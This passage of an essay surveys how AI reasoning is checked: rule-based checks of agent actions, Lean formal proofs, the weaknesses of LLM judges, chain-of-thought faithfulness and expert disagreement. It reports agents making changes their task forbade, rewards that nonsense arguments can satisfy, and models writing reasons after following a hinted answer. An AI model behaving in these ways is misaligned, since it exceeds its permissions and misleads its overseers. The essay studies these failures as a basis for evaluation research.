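The rule was certain to catch all 11 episodes with forbidden changes, because an episode counted as one of them only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the rule flags every such change. The middle column is a fairer test. There the rule missed more than half of the wrong decisions, mostly cases in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Sol caught more of the wrong decisions but also raised more false alarms. With the policy in its prompt, it marked as failures nearly three quarters of the episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

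The rule also needs part of the answer key. Im suggests that a company could supply this by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. For cancellations, though, the right decision depends on the fare, the timing and other conditions, so the company would have to turn much of its policy into code. After that, the check would cost almost nothing to run, and the agent's politeness would not affect the result.

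Mechanical systems also have faults. Im also had a model approve each change before the agent could make it, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one episode, the program that prepared the evidence cut every message to 800 characters. The order's status came at character 950, so it never reached the model, which rejected a legitimate change five times.

### Mathematics without a judge

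Formal proof is the most thorough form of mechanical checking. A computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians, and its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much labour to be a realistic alternative to judging. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

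On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. The community confirmed that the Lean statement of the hypothesis is right, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Programs did almost all of this work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Only the statement needed human judgement, and experts had already vetted it because it was part of Mathlib.

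Nobody therefore had to grade the reasoning, whereas a proof in ordinary prose needs an expert or a model judge to grade it. Lean also checks only the finished solution, so rewarding sound proofs puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. But the certificate doesn't explain the proof, and the community was still looking forward to work that would make its new ideas clear.

Much new mathematics is still released without such a check. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three manuscripts withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code, and Lean would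 not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

### Proving the wrong statement

A paper's Lean code may prove something other than the paper's main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

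A statement can also look right and be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that makes this claim about all "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this version is false.

Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A more dangerous mistake makes the theorem too easy to prove. If the author had added the condition $a < 0$, which no natural number meets, Lean would accept a proof of a line or two that had no bearing on Fermat's problem. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave people to manage it, since Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one its author meant.

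The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is larger when the definitions are new. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

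The checker can also be wrong. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura describes how a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture, written with AI assistance, passed both Lean and an outdated version of a second checker. The developers have fixed both programs, and Lean now comes with a checker that has been formally proven reliable. Breitner, who created that checker, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) having seen no AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. These bugs are rare, and developers can fix them for everyone at once, which is much harder to do with a judge's leniency.

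### What programs can check in expert reasoning

Most reasoning in medicine, law and philosophy has no equivalent of Lean. Supporters of mechanical checking argue that it still contains doses, citations, dates and calculations, which a program should check before any judge grades the reasoning. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) does this for questions about company finances. Its checker verifies the intermediate arithmetic and the sources of the figures. It doesn't need the right answer, so it can run while the model is in use.

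For the metformin question, a program could confirm from prescribing guidance that the patient should stop taking the drug, but the model got that right. The model's false claim about kidney damage is harder to check. A drug database might not list damage to kidney tissue as an effect of metformin, but a missing entry doesn't prove the claim false. Someone would have to foresee the mistake and write a rule for it, or leave the step to a judge who knows the pharmacology.

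In law, a program can check that a cited case exists and contains the quoted words, which is enough to catch an invented precedent. Deciding whether the case supports the argument requires interpretation. A program can also check deadlines. If a client has three years to sue over an injury from 4 March 2023, it can work out that 10 March 2026 is too late. But the lawyers may disagree about whether the three years began with the injury or when the client discovered it.

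Even a company's written policy can be hard to check by rule. In the main comparison, Im tested four graders on whether agents had complied with the policy in tau2-bench. None of the four, which included the rule and the benchmark's own scoring, agreed with the human labels more often than a grader that always answered yes. Im proposes setting aside the clauses that need interpretation and turning each of the others into a separate check on the agent's actions.

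In philosophy, the part of an argument that a proof checker can verify may be the least important. For example, a checker would confirm that "nobody acts freely" follows from the premises "every event has a cause" and "if every event has a cause, nobody acts freely." But philosophers disagree about the premises and about what it means to act freely.

Grading a whole trace by the parts a rule can check also risks rewarding bad reasoning. *Debate-to-Skill* (2026) trains a model to decide which software agent should handle a request, after setting out the arguments for and against. Its automatic reward gives 1 point for the right verdict, 0.1 for including every required section and 0.1 for naming valid agent skills. The reward does not test whether the argument makes sense, which the method is meant to teach separately through worked examples. A trace with the right verdict, every required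 section and valid skill names would therefore earn the full 1.2 points even if its argument were nonsense.

A grader can avoid this by using the program only to reject traces. The program would fail any trace with a wrong dose or an invented case, however highly the judge would have rated it. The remaining traces would not be presumed sound, and the judge would still have to assess their inferences, but fewer kinds of error could mislead it.

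## Can a judge find errors in reasoning it could not have produced?

Programs can check only part of an expert's reasoning, so judges have to assess the rest. The model they grade is often at least as capable in the subject as they are. Whether they can find its mistakes depends partly on how much easier it is to check an argument than to produce one.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a search, but anyone given the answer, 89 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap for factual knowledge. People recognise a name on a list more easily than they recall it, and a language model that checks a claim only has to choose between a few words, such as "true" and "false". *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) summarises a large literature as finding that verification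 is typically easier than generation. Developers rely on this when they have a model write many answers and a judge pick the best.

But the multiplication is easy to check because checking it doesn't require the work of finding the numbers. The claim that metformin damages kidney tissue can't be checked this way. It sounds plausible, and a judge that doesn't know how the body clears the drug has no other basis for grading it.

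### Agreement depends on knowing the answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this question directly in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three human labels, and the team excluded the 14% of responses without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

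The table gives each judge's kappa with the human labels when it graded one response at a time. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
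| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did worse on the questions it had failed, and most did little better than chance on them. Adding an expert's solution to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score on these questions from 0.16 to 0.81, so its main problem was not having the right answer, rather than the questions being harder to grade. With a reference, even the small Qwen model graded better than GPT-4o did without one. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of references, because the annotators had the same solutions in front of them when they labelled the responses.

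The first section described a 2023 remedy in which the judge solves the problem separately and uses its own solution as the reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that this works only if the solution is right. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, its own solutions raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others.

A judge can do worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one deliberately altered to be wrong. It was 0.69 with an expert's solution and 0.61 with a GPT-4o solution that people had confirmed. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's solution instead of writing their own. The check is necessary because model solutions are often wrong: of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that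 came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

These judges are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. But the problem probably just moves to harder questions, because people most want help with grading where the best models still fail.

### Letting the judge see more than the graded model

*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the judge "privileged information", which the graded model does not have. This can be a worked solution, grading advice for the particular question, earlier ratings with reasons, search results or, for questions about a picture, a written description of it.

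One study tested judges on worked solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved only about 10%. Experts and several model judges compared the same 136 pairs of model-written solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.34 to 0.71 when it had the official solution. But a program that compared only the final answers reached 0.60, so reading the solutions added fairly little to knowing the correct answer.

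On RewardBench, a general test of judges, grading guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. A model wrote some of the guidelines from 20 rated examples in each part of the benchmark, and the judge used them on that same part. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the guidelines to this benchmark's labels.

*Rethinking LLM Judges* tested ways of grading competition mathematics, and simple comparison did well there too. Having the judge compare the student's solution with a reference in a single pass was among the three best methods for all five models. More elaborate procedures, such as having models debate the grade, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

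For expert work, the main difficulty is getting a reference answer at all. A doctor who already had a correct worked answer about the patient would not need to ask a model. References can also be too narrow. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that when a model writes the list of acceptable answers, it leaves some out with no sign that the list is incomplete, and graders that rely on the list then reject correct work. Writing an answer key requires generating answers, so a model that is good at checking them may still do it badly.

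### When the judge names the error and gives the marks anyway

A judge can grade an answer wrongly even when it has a correct reference solution. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems. They gave four judges each transcribed answer, the reference solution and a marking scheme with points for each step. These judges can solve such problems almost perfectly.

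| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

In one problem, a student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove properties of it. The student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*, and did all the later work on the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini labeled the mistake a "Major Error" but gave 11 points, because the later steps followed correctly from it. Its feedback also pointed out that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

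In another case, a student found the sides of a triangle "by the Law of Cosines" without showing the algebra. Gemini treated the phrase as implying that the student had done the algebra and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. They attributed 26 to disagreement over how many points to deduct for a mistake, 20 to logical gaps for which Gemini deducted too little, and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. Some of these disagreements are about marking policy, since many teachers give credit for work that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. But the judges had the same marking scheme as the second human grader, whose scores were never two or more points away from the first grader's. Gemini did worse when told to verify the solution before scoring, with 34.8% of its scores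 off by at least two points. All four judges were more accurate on solutions written by models (discussed in a later section).

Judges also fill in missing steps in formal arguments. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model had to derive that something was "controlled". The problem included a rule that anything both "operational" and among the "dispensers" was controlled. The model stated that both conditions were met and drew the conclusion without citing the rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judges accepted it, apparently supplying the rule themselves.

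Better instructions can help models find errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omitted steps were the hardest kind of flaw for models to detect. Models caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error, and the false alarm rate was 20% with both. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound arguments.

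Some judges are too strict, and others are too lenient. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was strict when grading coding agents and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The grades a model gave differed substantially from those of the human examiners, who found that professional-sounding answers could hide "cardinal errors" of legal logic.

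### Planting faults in an agent's work

Real mistakes are hard to count, so *Time to REFLECT* (2026) plants known ones. Its benchmark, REFLECT, starts with records of work by research agents, which are models that search for sources and write a report. A language model rewrites one step or passage to introduce a particular fault, such as a claim that the evidence does not support, and leaves the rest unchanged. Two annotators then confirm that the edited version has the fault and the original does not.

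The judge scores each version separately and succeeds only if it gives the original the higher score. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning faults, with 45.7%. GPT-5.3-codex did best on tool-use faults, with 54.5%, and on faults in the final report, with 47.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 53.0% on tool use but only 19.3% on reasoning.

A tie counts as a failure, so these figures do not mean that judges preferred the faulty version about half the time. Qwen3-32B scored 0.0% on reasoning, so it must have given both versions the same score in nearly every pair. A judge might also notice a fault in one step of a long record and think it too small to change the overall score. The test therefore measures whether a fault lowers the grade, which matters most when the grade is a training reward or decides which answer a user sees.

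The judges did much better when they graded single steps or passages. GPT-5.4 caught 55.7% of faults in the process, up from 37.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.4%, up from 24.1%. This supports grading each step, but the judges were shown the edited step directly, which removed much of the search, and they still missed more than four in ten faults.

### Why a high pass rate hides missed errors

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

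Those judges would still look accurate, like the judge in the first section that passes every trace, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was wrong. A judge that accepts 96% of the correct feedback and catches 25% of the wrong feedback is right about 91% of the time, compared with about 92.5% for one that accepts everything.

The pass rate also hides differences between models. Jain and colleagues write it as

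$$P = g\,v^{+} + (1-g)(1-v^{-})$$

where $g$ is the share of a model's output that is right, $v^{+}$ the share of right output that the judge accepts, and $v^{-}$ the share of wrong output that it catches. With the judge above, a model that is right 92.5% of the time gets a pass rate of 94.4%. A much worse model that is right only 60% of the time still gets 87.6%. A difference of more than 32 percentage points shrinks to less than 7.

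Using a stronger model didn't solve this. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of wrong feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of right feedback (83.8%). Voting helped a little: a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the wrong feedback, and a rule that let any four judges reject an item caught 30.9%.

It is easier to correct the average than to find the individual errors. If people have labelled enough output to estimate $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$, the formula can be turned round:

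$$g = \frac{P-(1-v^{-})}{v^{+}+v^{-}-1}$$

For the judge above and a pass rate of 94.4%, this recovers 92.5%. Jain and colleagues fitted all these quantities together, using labelled feedback from five models, and their estimates of a model's accuracy were off by at most 1.2 percentage points, while a single judge could be off by as much as 17.6 points. The method assumes that a judge catches the same share of errors whichever model made them, which may not hold if a better model makes subtler mistakes. A student also cannot use it to find out which piece of feedback is wrong.

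### Does reading the reasoning help?

Seeing the reasoning behind an answer should help a judge grade it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked judges whether answers were correct, with and without the chain of thought that led to them. One set of answers came from the small model Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% of 500 factual questions right.

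| Judge | Answers accepted, without chain | Answers accepted, with chain | Correct verdicts, without chain | Correct verdicts, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% | 54.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

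The chains misled the weaker judges and helped two of the three stronger ones. One question was who the girl was in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The model placed the song on the wrong album, then made up a coherent story about a fan and named the wrong person. The album error can warn a judge that the answer is unreliable, but the reasoning looks careful unless the judge knows which album the song is on.

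Stronger judges had problems too. On a second set of factual questions, seeing the chain raised the share of all answers that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly rejected from 10.0% to 18.2%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge accepted more answers after reading them. Tu and colleagues suspect that its chains look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

A further test suggests that judges partly respond to how smoothly a chain reads. The team inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each chain. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Making all four statements false lowered acceptance further for four of the six judges, but not for GPT-4o. The judges in these experiments had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and might do better if they could work through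 the chain.

The errors of better models may not be easier to see. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well seven models' justifications helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Training and greater size made the models much more accurate, but their justifications were no more useful to raters, and sometimes less useful. Rewriting the justifications in another style made no difference, but adding relevant outside information did. This fits the results on reference answers, since a judge needs information that doesn't come from the model it is grading.

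### Which steps changed the answer

People read a chain of thought to learn how the model reached its answer, and they may ask a judge which steps mattered as well as whether the answer or argument is right. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges' views on which steps mattered with a measurement.

They used continuations, as developers do to label steps for process reward models, with 50 from just before each step and 50 from just after it. The step's importance is the change in how often the model arrives at the answer it originally gave:

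$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text up to and including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before the step})$$

In a geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two similar-looking steps that raised the possibility of a mistake. The first questioned the set-up of the problem and did not change the chance of the model reaching its final answer. The second checked the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, which raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

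Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test met this definition. Ordinary judges identified these steps better than random guessing would, but the best judge scored only one-ninth of the highest score that the measurement noise would allow.

The team then trained models for the task. When the better ones ranked steps from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. For solutions with a right answer, the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a limit of 72%. Wrong solutions may be easier because the consequential step is often the one in which the model finally states its answer.

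The graded models were small, and the largest judge had 32 billion parameters, so stronger judges might do better. But larger trained models did barely better than small ones, which suggests that the text may contain little of this information.

As with continuation labels, a step's importance in this sense is different from its soundness. If a model would work out a sum correctly every time, writing the sum down doesn't change its odds of reaching the solution, even though the argument needs that step. A judge could therefore grade every step of a proof correctly without being able to identify which one led the model to the solution.

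### Whether the model used its written reasoning

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful chain can still be sound. In an example from Du and colleagues, a small Qwen model judged who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that had a large effect on its answer. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model agreed with it 95% of the time and still wrote out its reasons, but only 15% of its responses contained such a step.

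Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested faithfulness by planting errors. They took solutions in which the model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the written reasoning drives the answer, the error should carry through to the final answer. They did this 21,238 times on three sets of questions.

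| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Ignored the error silently | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On easy mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step, but on hard reasoning it followed the error in about two cases out of five. The mathematics questions had different kinds of planted errors, but a further test suggested that difficulty was the main cause of the gap. Errors in numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, while errors in words misled it in 6.5% of cases on the grade-school problems.

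A language model sorted the continuations, and how it divided recoveries between silent and open changed greatly with the wording of its instructions. The last column is more reliable. Two people labelled 500 continuations and always agreed with each other on whether the model had followed the error. They agreed with the published labels 96% of the time, but thought that some of the wrong answers on the hard questions had other causes.

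The pattern fits the argument, made in the case against rewarding chains, that a model has to write down long reasoning but can do short reasoning without writing it down. The experiment used small, older models and errors that the models had not made themselves. It also tested only whether the text affects the answer. A model could depend on its written steps and still leave out another influence on its answer, such as what the user seems to want.

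A step in an easy problem may have had no effect on the answer, whether the step is sound or false. A judge that knows the subject or has a correct reference can establish that the reasons given for stopping metformin are true and support the advice, but it cannot tell from the text whether the model stopped the drug for those reasons. To find out, someone has to run the model again, for example with one of the steps changed or with a patient whose kidney function is only mildly reduced. This takes far more computing than reading the chain. Measuring every step of a 300-step chain the way Du and colleagues did would take about 15,000 continuations, and the result would apply only to that chain.

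## Do experts agree enough to set a standard?

Most of the tests described so far count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with an expert's grade. But if a second expert would also have disagreed with that grade, the judge may not be at fault. Disagreement among experts limits how high any judge can score against them. Whether better questions, better criteria or more experts would help depends on why the experts disagree.

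### Where physicians split

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, comes with a large public record of such disagreement. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then decided whether the response met one criterion, for example about referring the user to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases that each pair one response with one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, two physicians agreed about 77.5% of the time.

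Much of the agreement between physicians could be due to chance, because 77% of the grades were passes. Two graders who each passed 77% of responses at random would agree 65% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. A judge that passed every response without reading it would agree with a physician 77% of the time, almost as often as another physician does. Macro F1, the measure OpenAI reports, would give such a judge about 0.44. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme.

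Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of the variation in grades. Differences in strictness between physicians explained 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% was at the level of the individual case. Retraining or dropping harsh graders would therefore achieve little. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the rate of splits by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians also agreed no more often within their own specialty, although the researchers had to guess specialties from the cases each physician had graded.

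The paper attributes the 81.8% to two kinds of noise. A physician may grade certain kinds of cases in a consistent but personal way (pattern noise), or may grade the same case differently on another day (occasion noise). No physician graded a case twice, so the data don't show how much each contributes. Occasion noise could be large. The paper cites a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

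The 81.8% also includes differences between responses that physicians agree on, because the statistical model had no separate term for the case. If two physicians both pass one response and both fail another on the same criterion, that difference goes into the residual. The rate at which pairs of physicians disagree gives a rough estimate of how much each source contributes. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance within cases is half that rate, here 0.22/2, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. About 61% of the variation therefore comes from physicians grading the same case differently, and about 23% from differences between responses that they agree on.

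Disagreement was highest on borderline responses. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases in the band where nearly all grades were passes, and on 38.5% in the band where fewer than half were passes. Part of this difference arises because the same grades define both the quality of a response and the disagreement about it. An analysis that reduced this overlap still found the effect, but the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

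Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

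Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking metformin but does not give a kidney filtration rate, and a model replies with the rule for each range of values. One physician may pass the reply as complete, while another fails it because the model should have asked for the number. When the medical evidence itself is uncertain, physicians can still agree that a good response should admit it, which may be why this uncertainty made no measurable difference to how often they disagreed. (The confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect remains possible.) Benchmark authors can supply missing context, which should reduce disagreement. But missing context, too, explains only about 3% of the variation, so most disagreement would remain.

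Physicians may also disagree about what a good answer should contain. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, built a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria from physicians. For 285 of the cases, other physicians wrote answers of their own, and an independent group graded them. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria. The team therefore gives a model no credit for a case unless its answer meets at least ten. If $s$ is the number of criteria met, the credit is

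$$\frac{\max(0,\; s-9)}{21}$$

so an answer that meets ten criteria earns about 5% and one that meets all thirty earns 100%. By this measure a typical physician scores close to zero. The eleven models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria according to a GPT-5.1 judge, compared with 34% for the physicians according to their colleagues.

These figures don't show that the models are better doctors, because more than half of the physicians in the pool were still in training, and a doctor writing a short answer leaves out many things that a checklist rewards. Reviewers endorsed nearly all of the criteria in *PRBench*, but endorsing a criterion is easier than thinking of it unprompted. Experts can therefore all accept a rubric even if few of them would meet its standard.

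### The highest score a judge could reach

A simple model shows how expert disagreement limits a judge. Suppose every case has a right label, each expert gives that label with probability $p$, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

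With the 77.5% from HealthBench, $p$ is about 0.87. A judge that always gave the right label would agree with a single expert only about 87% of the time (the expert ceiling), because the expert would be wrong on the rest.

Studies often present the agreement between experts, here 77.5%, as the goal for a judge. In this model, a judge that agrees with an expert that often is no more accurate than a single expert and gets 13% of cases wrong. A more accurate judge would agree with experts more often. If a judge is right with probability $q$ and its errors are also independent, it agrees with an expert at a rate of $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, so agreement of 80% would mean that it is right about 90% of the time.

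The 87% is only illustrative, because real graders don't meet the formula's assumptions. The judge that passes everything agrees with physicians 77% of the time, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 86%, but its errors depend heavily on the case. Cases also vary in difficulty. If experts always agreed on half of the cases and agreed on only 55% of the others, the overall rate would still be 77.5%, but the ceiling would fall from 87% to 83%.

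Shared errors are a bigger problem. Suppose that in 10% of cases every expert relies on the same outdated guideline and gives the same wrong label, and that their mistakes elsewhere are independent. If their overall agreement is still 77.5%, each expert is right only 77% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with an expert in 77% of cases, slightly less often than the experts agree with each other. A judge that had learned the same outdated guideline but was right everywhere else would reach 87%, so ranking judges by their agreement with experts would place it above the perfect judge.

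If no label is right, a judge's agreement with physicians still has a ceiling, but not because some physicians are mistaken. Suppose 60% of all physicians would pass a response and 40% would fail it, each for defensible reasons. Two random physicians would agree 52% of the time, and a judge could agree with at most 60% of physicians, by saying "pass". A judge that said "fail" would score lower without having reasoned any worse.

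### Rating arguments that have no agreed conclusion

Experts in philosophy rarely agree on conclusions, so a dataset of right answers would be hard to build. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by having experts rate arguments instead. Two people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that an objection to it is sensible or misses the point. The dataset, now called LMCA, pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on subjects including ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

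Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality measures how much the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false, and strength measures how far the critique refutes those claims. The others cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality. The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. The rules also cover many awkward cases. For example, a false illustration added to a good argument lowers its correctness but usually not its strength, and reporting that most philosophers reject a view does not count toward strength.

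One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie has a moral duty, an "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie really does have this duty.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person who rejects all morality could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. A second critique locates the moral claim in premise 2, which says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true and so implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave the second critique scores between 0.95 and 1.

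Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. Its written assessment stated that premise 1 describes a belief, which is grounds for rejecting the critique, but still accepted that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. The experts also show that people can agree here without agreeing on whether morality can be based on facts.

Another position is that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets voters be honest instead of strategic. Four experts rated a critique of this position that uses the example of a voter who likes A slightly more than B and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, this voter should support only A, which is a strategic choice.

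| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Strength | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The strength scores range from 0.55 to 0.94, but the overall scores are within 0.08 of each other. The experts differ about what the critique is attacking. Someone who thinks it attacks only the claim about honesty will rate it strong but not very central, while someone who thinks it attacks approval voting as a whole will rate it central but weaker. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of strength and centrality. Measuring agreement separately on each rubric item would make this look like a dispute between experts, when it is mostly an ambiguity in the rubric.

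To measure agreement more carefully, four to six people independently rated 52 critiques, then discussed them in seven to eight hours of meetings. The organisers told them to change a score only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. Most large differences came from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion brought nearly all the ratings to within 0.3 of each other.

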